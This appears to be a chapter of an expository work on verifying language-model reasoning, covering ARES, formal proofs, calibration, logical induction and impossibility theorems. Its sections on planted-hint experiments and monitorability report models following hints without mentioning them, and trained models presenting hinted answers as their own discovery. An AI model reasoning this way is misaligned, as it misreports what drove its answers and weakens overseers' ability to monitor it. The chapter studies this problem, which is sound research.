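Small error rates compound over a long trace, as they do in Cyc's hundred-step arguments. If each step has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, a twenty-step trace has about an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of containing no mistakes. To raise that to 95 per cent, a model would need to be right about 99.74 per cent of the time on each step.

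In real traces, one wrong step tends to spoil the steps built on it. Mistakes therefore cluster instead of occurring independently, and wholly correct traces are more common than the calculation suggests. A model may also notice a mistake and go back to fix it. But a checker's errors accumulate over the steps of a trace too. If a checker wrongly rejects 1 per cent of correct steps, independently, it will find fault with about 18 per cent of wholly correct twenty-step traces.

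Clusters of mistakes cause a separate problem. Suppose a question states that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. A trace miscopies the fraction as 3/5, turns the equation into 5x = 9x − 20 (the last number should have been 21), and concludes that x = 5, when the right answer is 14. That conclusion follows from the line before it, so a language model asked to judge the whole trace at once may mark it as correct.

### How ARES scores a trace

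*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce ARES, a method that relies on an earlier step only as often as that step passes its own check. ARES needs an *entailment model*, which takes premises and a claim and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the premises support the claim. Given that Sarah put on her running shoes, stretched by the pavement and saw the sun setting, such a model might return 0.85 for "Sarah is going for an evening run". The paper uses ordinary language models as entailment models and has them choose among seven labels, from "very likely" (1) through "neutral" (0.5) to "very unlikely" (0).

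ARES then works as follows:

1. Someone divides the material into *base claims*, which come from the question or its documents, and *derived claims*, which are the steps of the trace.
2. The program draws a set of premises by including each base claim with a chosen probability, 95 per cent in the main experiments.
3. The entailment model scores the first derived claim against this set.
4. The program adds that claim to the set with a probability equal to its score, so a claim that scores 0.8 joins in about four rounds out of five.
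5. The program repeats the last two operations for each later claim in turn.
6. After N rounds, the program averages each claim's scores and flags any claim whose average is below a threshold. You and colleagues chose the threshold using traces with known errors.

Suppose a chain has twenty steps and the base claims are always included as premises. Each step scores 0.99 if the previous step is also among the premises and 0 if it is not. The average score for the twentieth step will then be close to 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. A low score late in the chain can therefore come from a weak step much earlier, and a reader who cares about the conclusion needs to know that.

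You and colleagues prove a guarantee about the averages. Let m be the number of derived claims, and let τₖ be the average that claim k would get over infinitely many rounds. If

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, all m estimates are within ε of their true values τₖ. For ten claims, with ε and δ both set to 0.1, this takes 265 rounds. The proof is short. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the chance of missing by more than ε on any one claim at no more than 2e^(−2Nε²). Multiplying by m bounds the chance of missing on at least one of them.

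The theorem holds for any entailment model, even a useless one. If the model gave every claim a score of 1, ARES would estimate that score exactly. So the guarantee covers only the error from running a limited number of rounds. Whether a high score means a step is right depends on the entailment model, and You and colleagues report that one they used, the small Qwen3-4B, often accepted claims that did not follow. ARES also relies on an outside judgment of whether the base claims are true, and it cannot find a mistake inside a single claim.

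Its results depend heavily on the kind of trace. You and colleagues compared it with judging the whole trace at once, with scoring each step against everything before it, and with scoring each step against the base claims alone. The table gives their results with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. The measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing good steps and bad ones, and is 1 for a perfect checker:

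| Test | ARES | Whole trace at once | Against all earlier claims | Against base claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.596 | 0.484 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.381 | 0.699 | 0.594 |
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.628 | 0.491 | 0.619 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.530 | 0.428 | 0.589 |

ARES did best by far on ClaimTrees, which You and colleagues built to contain long chains of dependent errors. Each chain applies rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG", but one of the rules does not exist, so the step that uses it and every later step are unsound. ARES still scored at least 0.89 on chains of fifty steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

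On the two tests that use more natural reasoning, ARES did as well as the best alternative. You and colleagues explain that dependent errors are less common there and that annotators have not always marked them. With Qwen3-4B as the entailment model, ARES came first only on ClaimTrees. In another experiment on PRMBench, each method had to pick the correct solution from a pair. When the choice was based on the last step's score, ARES was right 66 per cent of the time and no other method exceeded 31 per cent. When it was based on the average score of all the steps, ARES was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for simply checking each step against everything before it.

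ARES is therefore a good way to keep early mistakes from affecting later judgements, but the accuracy of those judgements still depends largely on the model that makes them. Both models tested are weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one would probably raise the scores of every method in the table.

### Putting the steps into logic

A stricter approach removes the entailment model and has a proof kernel decide whether a conclusion follows. Ren's system for questions about tables, described earlier, works this way, so the language model can't get an answer verified by writing persuasive text. The system also grades evidence as verified, supported, plausible or speculative, and caps a conclusion's grade at that of its weakest premise. In ARES, by contrast, a doubtful step can still contribute to a high score.

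When Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus had to write the formal goals themselves, Ren's 120 questions ended like this:

| Outcome | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| Question open to more than one reading | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistake in the test's own answer | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Formal goal did not match the question | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| System abstained | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Model gave up before finding a proof | 4.2% | 0.0% |

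Sonnet got fewer answers right when it had to provide a proof than when it had the same tools without that requirement, when it got 95 per cent right. But the system withheld an answer in eight of the cases where Sonnet failed to find a proof, whereas nothing in the ordinary version distinguished its six wrong answers from its correct ones. The four mismatched goals are more worrying, because no kernel can detect them.

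Ren's method also covers much less than ARES, because someone has to approve the rules for reading each source. Approving them is worthwhile for a table that thousands of people consult, but nobody could do it for every sentence in a long trace about a patient's symptoms or a company's prospects.

Translation into logic can sometimes provide faithfulness as well. In Faithful CoT (Lyu et al., 2023), a language model translates the question into a program, and an ordinary solver runs the program to get the answer. The program faithfully records how the solver reached the answer, but not why the model wrote that program. Ren's proofs are less faithful because the model picks an answer first and then looks for a proof of it, so the proof can be flawless without showing how the model reached the answer.

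### Testing faithfulness with planted hints

To test faithfulness, researchers need to know what influenced the answer, so they usually add the influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, note its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint is the likely cause, and a faithful trace should mention it.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two models with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the traces where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Both are reasoning models, meaning that their developers trained them to write long traces before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention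 planted cues significantly more often than other models do.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 newer or updated open models with 498 questions on academic subjects. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7 per cent of the traces in those cases relied on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate.

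These figures look much better than Anthropic's, but the comparison is unsafe. DeepSeek-R1 took part in both experiments and went from 39 to 74.8 per cent. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the judges applied different criteria. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young examined the effect of the judge by grading the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A search for telltale phrases counted 74.4 per cent of them as faithful. The same search, followed by a vote among three language models on the remaining traces, counted 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's 69.7 per cent was the lowest of the three. The gap between the last two methods varied with the hint:

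| What the hint told the model | Phrase search plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data gives this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

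The professor's row shows why the judges disagree. A trace may mention that a professor favours B and that it is best to work the problem out independently, then reach B by a strained argument. The phrase search counts this as faithful because the trace mentions the professor. Sonnet required an acknowledgement that the answer depended on the professor, which this trace lacks. The choice of judge also changes the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the more generous method and seventh under Sonnet.

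The question Sonnet answers is closer to what faithfulness means, so its figures deserve more weight. Still, a single language model's verdict is hardly a fixed standard, and a rate of 70 or 80 per cent can't be treated as a property of a model the way its parameter count can.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less about the hint. In a rougher keyword count, *Lie to Me* found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent of traces and zero per cent of answers.

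### Unfaithful or merely incomplete?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that these experiments fail to distinguish incomplete traces from inaccurate ones. A network's computation involves a vast number of small influences, and a few sentences have to leave most of them out. A trace that omits the hint may therefore still describe the rest of the reasoning accurately.

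Researchers studied three small models whose traces nearly always failed the hint test. In one experiment they replaced each failed trace with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings more than 20 per cent of the answers changed, so the model had been using those traces to reach its answer. In a second experiment they sampled many traces for each question and looked for at least one that mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint, one model produced such a trace for nearly 90 per cent of questions within 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50 per cent. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in hidden data or a visual mark.

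These results show that a model does not always settle on its answer before writing the trace. They give less support to the claim that traces explain the answer. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of its traces would still have about a 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but a user normally sees one trace. A trace can also affect the answer while hiding the answer's main cause. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to write a slanted argument for B, and the argument then leads it to choose B. Deleting the argument may well change the answer, but a user who read the argument would still not know that the hint had influenced it.

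Whether an omission matters depends on what the user would have done with the missing information. Written reasoning doesn't need to mention every small influence on an answer. But in these experiments the hint alone changed the model's choice, and it pointed to a wrong answer, so a reader would especially want to know that the reasoning left it out.

### When a hint takes work to use

A model may be less able to hide its use of a hint when it has to work out what the hint means. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their simple hint put the wrong answer in a tag beside the question. Their complex hints gave a rule, such as a modular arithmetic calculation, that the model had to work through to find the option the hint favoured. They used only questions that the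 model could usually answer without a hint, so that it would not follow the hint just because it needed help.

The models' reasoning traces often didn't mention simple hints. GPT-5.5 switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it would have chosen that answer with no hint, compared with only 3 points for GPT-OSS-120B. With complex hints, this gap fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most models. Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but its traces almost always mentioned them.

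Nwadike and colleagues' account of how these models compute suggests why. A model produces each word fragment in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps per pass. For a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results in the text and use them in later passes. If using a hint takes more steps than one pass allows, some of those steps should therefore appear in the trace. As Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't confirm that this is the whole explanation, because a model that has to spell out a dubious hint may also be less likely to follow it.

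Models differ in how much they can work out without writing it down. On hints that required multiplying large numbers, writing a trace raised GPT-5.5's rate of decoding them by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Opus 4.8's by at most 12, because Opus could do most of that multiplication without writing anything. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a study that OpenAI researchers published a few weeks earlier.

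So far, models often mention hints even when they could have used them silently. Dhoot and colleagues found that silent use never exceeded 30 per cent for any combination of model and complex hint. They suspect that this openness is a habit from training, but training can also weaken it. In one family of models with released versions from several stages of training, traces were most open after the model had learned from worked examples. At that stage, the model would often derive the right answer in its trace, note that the hint disagreed, and describe giving in. After later training on comparisons between better and worse responses, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own discovery.

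### Does a checked answer need a faithful trace?

One reply to these findings is that they don't matter if someone can check the answer, as with the factors of 8,051. If a proof kernel accepts a proof of the answer, it makes no difference whether the answer came from a guess, the training data or a planted hint.

The reply is correct for deductive proofs because deduction is monotonic, which means that if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows when more are added. A proof may leave out the model's real motives and much relevant information, but if its premises are true, nothing it left out can make its conclusion false.

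Arguments from evidence don't have this property. Suppose a model recommends a drug because a supplier's note in its prompt praised it. The trace contains three true statements: the patient has high blood pressure, the drug lowers blood pressure, and it suits people of the patient's age. ARES would probably pass every step, and a doctor who checked only the trace would find no mistake. But the trace leaves out that the patient takes another medicine that makes the drug dangerous.

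A faithful trace would have mentioned the supplier's note, giving the doctor a reason to look for what was missing. The doctor could also protect the patient by reading the whole medical record, but that means redoing most of the model's work. The omission is a version of Jones's mistake about the flying saucer, and a checker with access only to the trace cannot catch it.

Checking answers is also a poor way to predict how a model will do next time. Most hint experiments use wrong hints, so an answer key would expose the failures even if the traces did not. Use of a correct hint is harder to detect because the resulting answer is correct. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its traces acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. If the answers to test questions leaked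 into the prompt, a model could get perfect scores and produce sensible traces, then fail once the leak was fixed.

Hint experiments are of limited help to the doctor because they measure how often a model's traces include causes that researchers planted, and can't show whether this particular trace has left out a supplier's note. The doctor would be safer treating the trace as an argument from an advocate with unknown motives, and spending less time checking whether each sentence follows than looking for information in the patient's record that the argument leaves out.

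## What counts as good reasoning when nothing can be proved?

A doctor who prescribes a drug usually has good reasons to expect it to help, but no proof. Records of past patients do not logically imply anything about the next one. Weather forecasts, legal judgements and most scientific laws also rest on evidence that does not prove them. A general system that used only sound rules of inference could derive only what its premises already imply, so it could not answer most of the questions people would ask it.

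Uncertainty can remain even when a question has a provable answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons someone might be unsure what a computer will print. The computer's input may depend on a coin toss that nobody has seen, in which case only an observation can help. Or the computer may be working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which follows from the definition of π but which the person has not calculated. A system with limited time has to cope with both kinds of uncertainty, and soundness alone does not determine how sure it should be.

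### Coherence and calibration

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. A certain truth must have probability 1, for instance, and if two things cannot both happen, the chance that one of them does is the sum of their chances. A reasoner who breaks these laws can be sold a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain also at 60 per cent, and will bet at those prices. A bookmaker sells her two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She pays $1.20 and collects $1, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the idea to argue for standard probability theory.

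The same laws govern how evidence should change a probability. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients with a bad cough have pneumonia, and that X-rays show a shadow in 180 of those 200 and in 80 of the other 800. Of the 260 patients with a shadow, 180 have pneumonia, so finding a shadow raises the probability of pneumonia from 20 to about 69 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Here the competitors are the other causes of a cough, which seldom produce a shadow. If they produced one as often as pneumonia does, finding a shadow would leave the probability at 20 per cent.

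Testers can detect incoherence without knowing the right answers, which is useful for forecasts whose outcome nobody will know for years. Suppose a language model gives a new bridge a 40 per cent chance of opening by June and a 35 per cent chance of opening by December. A bridge that opens by June has also opened by December, so the second figure can't be lower than the first. If each ticket paid $1 when its forecast came true, a bettor could buy the December ticket from the model for 35 cents, sell it the June ticket for 40, and be at least 5 cents ahead whatever happened. The size of the model's guaranteed loss roughly measures the error. Testers can also check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent, or that "A and B" is never more probable than A alone.

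These checks have the same weakness as the search for contradictions in the blood bank's rules. Someone has to specify how the questions are related, and a forecaster can pass every check while being wrong about the world. Someone who gave the Sahara a 90 per cent chance of rain and a 10 per cent chance of staying dry every day would be coherent. No bookmaker could construct a Dutch book against him, but he would probably lose money betting at those odds.

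Calibration catches that mistake because it compares probabilities with what happens: rain should fall on about 30 per cent of the days to which a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance. But calibration doesn't guarantee that her forecasts are useful. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and compare two forecasters:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Days with that forecast | Rainy days among them |
|---|---|---|---|
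| Anna | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| Ben | 90% | 20 | 18 |
| Ben | 15% | 80 | 12 |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help people decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, takes both qualities into account. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. Anna scores 0.21 and Ben scores 0.12.

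Calibration also depends on which questions the tester groups together. Suppose a model makes 300 claims with 80 per cent confidence, 200 about geography and 100 about drug doses. If it is right about 190 of the first group and 50 of the second, it is right 80 per cent of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated. But a doctor who asks it about doses would get a wrong answer half the time. The tester can divide the questions more finely, but then each group contains fewer answers and chance has more influence on the result. Even for a perfectly calibrated system, the number of correct answers among 100 such claims typically varies by about four in either direction.

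### Judging a belief by the system's own evidence

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A system might give a statement a probability of 50 per cent because it has a thousand evenly balanced observations, or because it knows almost nothing. Wang (2011) argues that a system open to new evidence needs at least two numbers for each belief, because one number doesn't contain enough information to revise the belief.

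Wang's Non-Axiomatic Logic is built on this idea. Temple University's *Measurements of Uncertainty*, a set of notes for Wang's course, uses the statement "ravens are black" as an example. A black raven is evidence for it, a raven of another colour is evidence against it, and anything that isn't a raven is irrelevant. If w⁺ is the amount of favourable evidence and w is the total, the two numbers are:

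- *frequency*: f = w⁺ / w
- *confidence*: c = w / (w + k)

The constant k is the amount of future evidence the system should compare its past evidence with. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) gives its usual value as 1.

Suppose it rained on 8 of the 10 days when a barometer fell. The statement "a falling barometer brings rain" then has a frequency of 0.8 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. One more observation would change the frequency to either 8/11 (0.73) or 9/11 (0.82). With 80 cases out of 100, the frequency would still be 0.8 but the confidence would be 0.99, and one more observation would hardly change the frequency. Confidence therefore measures how stable a belief is. According to the Temple University notes, high confidence does not mean that a statement is closer to reality.

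The *revision rule* adds up evidence from different sources. If a second observer recorded rain on only 1 of 5 days when the barometer fell, the combined record is 9 out of 15. The frequency drops to 0.6, but the confidence rises to 15/16, or about 0.94, because the system has more evidence even though its sources disagree. The rule applies only if the sources share no evidence. If the second observer had copied some days from the first one's notebook, adding the records would count those days twice, so the system would keep whichever record had the higher confidence.

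Wang (2013), in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, a paper from the early 1990s, shows the rule at work on a generalization. The system receives information about doves, swans and penguins, and uses each in turn as evidence about whether birds fly:

| Evidence so far | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% of doves fly | 0.9 | 0.288 |
| About 90% of swans fly | 0.9 | 0.447 |
| No penguins fly | 0.6 | 0.548 |

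The penguins lower the frequency without refuting the generalization, and the system would reach the same result if it had heard about them first. But the result depends on which birds people happened to mention. Penguins count as much as doves here, so 0.6 is a poor estimate of the proportion of the world's birds that can fly.

Wang contrasts this with the Bayesian calculation used for the X-ray. That method needs evidence that is definitely true or false, about a statement to which the system has already given a probability. It also can't raise a probability of zero. These restrictions matter for a general system, which will meet new concepts and half-reliable reports. The complaint about missing information is less convincing, because Bayesian statisticians can keep a distribution of possible frequencies instead of a single number. That distribution is much narrower after 80 cases out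 of 100 than after 8 out of 10.

The two approaches are also more similar than they look. Wang's system chooses between competing answers by calculating an expectation, which *Basic Inference Rules* (Wang, Hammer and Johansson, 2022) gives as e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5. Substituting the definitions of f and c gives e = (w⁺ + k/2) / (w + k). A Bayesian would get the same number by starting with k imaginary observations, half of them favourable. So k has much the same effect as a prior probability, although *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) describes Wang's rules as avoiding such assumptions.

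The choice of k can change which answer a system prefers. Temple University's *Basic Inference* considers when n successes out of n becomes better than 19 out of 20. With k = 1, six out of six ties with 19 out of 20, so a system would prefer seven out of seven to 19 out of 20. With k = 2, the value in Wang's early paper, the tie comes at nine out of nine. The evidence can't determine which value of k is right.

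### Can such a system be held to soundness?

Wang (2004) argues in *Experience-Grounded Semantics* that classical soundness is the wrong standard for a system that has finite processing capacity, must meet deadlines, and is open to any statement or question its language can express. Classical soundness takes truth to be agreement with a state of affairs that no later discovery can change. An open system can't safely give that status to any statement about the world, since new experience may count against it. The system also needs induction to deal with anything new, and soundness would rule induction out because it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

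Wang instead defines truth as the degree to which the system's experience supports a statement. A rule is then justified if the numbers attached to its conclusion properly reflect the evidence for its premises. In deduction, premises with frequencies f₁ and f₂ and confidences c₁ and c₂ give a conclusion with frequency f₁f₂ and confidence f₁f₂c₁c₂. If all four values are 0.9, the conclusion has a frequency of 0.81 and a confidence of about 0.66, so a long chain of uncertain steps ends in a conclusion with very little confidence.

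Wang's argument shows that soundness shouldn't be the only standard, but not that a system should give up soundness where proof is possible, as in the Fermat project. Its definition of truth also has a serious problem. If a thousand people separately told a system the same popular misconception, the system would give it a frequency and a confidence close to 1. By Wang's standard, the system would have reasoned well and the misconception would be true to a high degree.

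Li (2012), in *A Non-Classical Syllogism with Self-control*, raises the related objection that someone with a full history of the knowledge base could work out all these truth values from relations between sentences, without referring to the world. Li also argues that a "non-axiomatic" system, viewed over its whole life, is a series of ordinary axiomatic systems. Wang allows some theorems about the logic to enter the system with complete certainty, and Li objects that no procedure determines which ones.

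A system can have sound evidence and rules that each look reasonable, yet combine them into a dangerous action. In Xu's example, pressing a button is usually followed by no injury (frequency 0.9), but pressing it while a light is on is often followed by injury (0.7). Programmers have commonly represented "avoid injury" as the goal of bringing about "no injury". Since pressing the button is usually followed by no injury, this goal gives the system a reason to press it, and the system may do so even when the light is on. Xu attributes the mistake to the way programmers represent avoidance and proposes a separate kind of "anti-goal".

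### Uncertainty about mathematics

Counting cases is of limited help with the digit of π, and ordinary probability theory leaves no room for doubt about it. If A implies B, coherence requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Coherence would likewise have required mathematicians to be certain of Fermat's Last Theorem before Wiles proved it in 1995, and a bookmaker who had known the proof in 1990 could have made a sure profit from anyone who doubted the theorem.

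Garrabrant and colleagues' solution is to limit what the bookmaker can work out. They imagine a market in mathematical statements:

1. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true, so its price is the reasoner's probability.
2. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.
3. Traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell at the day's prices.
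4. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not.

The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A trader is efficient, roughly, if the time it needs to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A reasoner that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor.

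Many good properties follow, and the proofs often work by describing a trader who would get rich if the property failed:

- The price of each sentence settles down. If it rose and fell by a substantial amount forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.
- The prices run ahead of the proofs. If an efficient program lists one theorem after another, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof will take far longer to find.
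- If there is no efficient way to predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n.
- A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute never settles at exactly $0 or $1.
- In the limit, the prices are coherent.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the second property to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs, and once Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to trust the next one before proving it. The criterion also covers sentences about the reasoner itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A low price makes this sentence true and a high price makes it false, so any definite opinion seems to refute itself. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states that a logical inductor's prices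 for a series of such sentences approach 50 cents.

"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. For any trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. The algorithm combines more and more traders from the list of possible traders into one "supertrader", and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader can't exploit them over time.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. Its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. A market can set absurd prices for its first billion days and still meet the criterion, as long as its later prices are good enough. An inspector therefore can't tell from any finite record of a system's prices whether the system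 is a logical inductor.

The theory is still useful as evidence that a computable reasoner can have many virtues together, though not every one. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can both be coherent in the limit and become certain of every true generalization about numbers as it checks more of the cases.

### Must a learner prove that it will succeed?

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, want to bring proof back into learning from experience. They observe that a proof kernel can check a language model's proof however the model found it, but that nothing similar can check a probability. Rain tomorrow is compatible with a true chance of 30, 50 or 90 per cent. They conclude that the learner itself has to supply a proof, and they prove that, by their definition, a machine learns a true probability if and only if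 it meets two conditions:

- *Truth Condition*: its estimates converge to the true probability.
- *Assurance Condition*: it can derive this convergence from mathematics and its record of observations, and so gives it a probability of exactly 1.

Kim and Kang call a machine that meets only the Truth Condition a "lucky guesser". It resembles BonJour's clairvoyant, who was right about where the President was but had no grounds for the belief.

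A probability of 0.99 would not satisfy the Assurance Condition. Convergence is a claim about infinitely many future forecasts, so no number of observations can confirm it. Only a derivation can, and a derivation either exists or doesn't. Kim and Kang also argue that a learner without this certainty would have to allow for possible error infinitely many times, even if all those forecasts were correct.

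Statisticians' proofs of convergence usually assume something about the data, such as that each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. Kim and Kang don't accept such assumptions, because no finite record can establish them. They also consider the assumptions circular. To count how often its forecasts are wrong, a learner forecasting rain would need to know which days had the same true chance of rain, and that is part of what it is trying to learn.

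The charge of circularity seems too strong for simple cases. Assuming that a coin has some fixed bias is different from assuming what the bias is, and the standard proof shows that the proportion of heads converges to the bias whatever its value. The assumption of a fixed bias may be false, for example if someone kept bending the coin, but people can state it openly and look for signs that it has failed. Barwise thought engineers should treat any mathematical model this way.

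The strict standard also leaves very little that a machine can learn. Kim and Kang's main example is an "ideal corpus" of every sentence that people have used up to a given date. The probability of a sentence is its share of the corpus, which a machine can derive by counting. Counting works because the corpus contains everything that determines the answer. But no real machine has such a corpus, and a sentence that nobody had used before would get a probability of zero. People give language models new sentences all the time, and Kim and Kang list the probability of such sentences as an open problem.

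Weather forecasting looks even harder to fit in. Any record of past weather is compatible with a future in which the old patterns continue and with one in which they stop. Without some assumption connecting past weather to future weather, a forecaster who had been well calibrated for fifty years would be in the same category as someone who had picked numbers at random and happened to do well.

Kim and Kang answer the complaint that their standard is too strict by pointing out that a machine may make mistakes at first, as long as it can prove that its estimates will eventually be as accurate as anyone likes. But that could take a very long time, as it could for a logical inductor. A doctor who has to treat a patient now would get more help from a measured error rate on similar patients, even though it rests on the unproved assumption that this patient is like the others.

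### Separating the theories from the calculations

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a "Scientist AI" whose uncertainty would be easier to examine. It would form theories about the world and answer questions, but not act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a design with two parts that learn separately. The *world model* contains theories that could explain the observed data, each weighted by its probability. The *inference machine* uses those weighted theories to calculate the probability of any answer to any question.

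Suppose the world model gives a weight of 70 per cent to a theory on which a drug has a 10 per cent chance of harming a patient, and 30 per cent to a theory on which the chance is 60 per cent. The correct probability of harm is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. If the inference machine used only the leading theory, it would answer 0.1. *AI and World Models* describes using the system as a guardrail for an AI agent. If the guardrail was supposed to block any action with more than a 20 per cent chance of harm, this error would cause it to allow the drug.

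The separation makes this kind of error easier to find. Developers can train the inference machine on artificial data from simulations based on the world model, so they don't need a real patient for every example. They can also check its answers in cases simple enough to calculate exactly. These checks test the calculations, but not the theories. If the patient takes another medicine and no theory in the world model covers the interaction, a perfect inference machine will still calculate the wrong risk. The early-warning station in Greenland failed in a similar way because nobody had accounted for the moon.

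Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea. *AI and World Models*, published in January 2026, notes that the proposal does not explicitly define the world model's scope, which may or may not include people's social and mental lives. A model limited to physics and biology might predict a drug's effects on the body but not whether a frightened patient will take it.

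## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

A coherent, well-calibrated system can still make mistakes. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that some universal checkers cannot exist. Such a checker would examine any reasoning system and decide whether its answers would always be right, or its actions always safe. Several recent papers apply the classical theorems to AI, and a few conclude that nobody can verify a general system at all. The theorems are correct, but they concern a checker that must judge every possible program, which users rarely need.

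### The halting problem and its relatives

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop when run on that input.

If D existed, someone could write a program G that takes the code of a program P and uses D to find out whether P halts when its input is its own code. G would loop forever if D answered "yes" and stop if D answered "no". When run on its own code, G would therefore do the opposite of D's answer. D would be wrong in either case, so it cannot exist.

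People can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. But a program that has run for a year may stop tomorrow or run forever, and no method can determine which in every case.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything else a program might do. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

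Rice's theorem implies that no checker can always tell whether a program doubles the number it is given. To see why, take any program P and write a new program that, given a number n, runs P for n steps. It returns 2n if P is still running and 2n + 1 if P has stopped. The new program doubles every number exactly when P never halts, so a checker that could always recognize doubling programs could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to safety, because a program that simulates P and then deletes a patient's records is harmful exactly when P halts. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, which is easy to check.

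Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, are about formal theories. In their modern form, both apply to any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. By the first theorem, there are statements that the theory can neither prove nor refute. By the second, the theory cannot prove its own consistency, which is why Harrison needed a stronger system to prove HOL Light sound. (Löb's theorem, a close relative, matters most for systems that rewrite themselves.)

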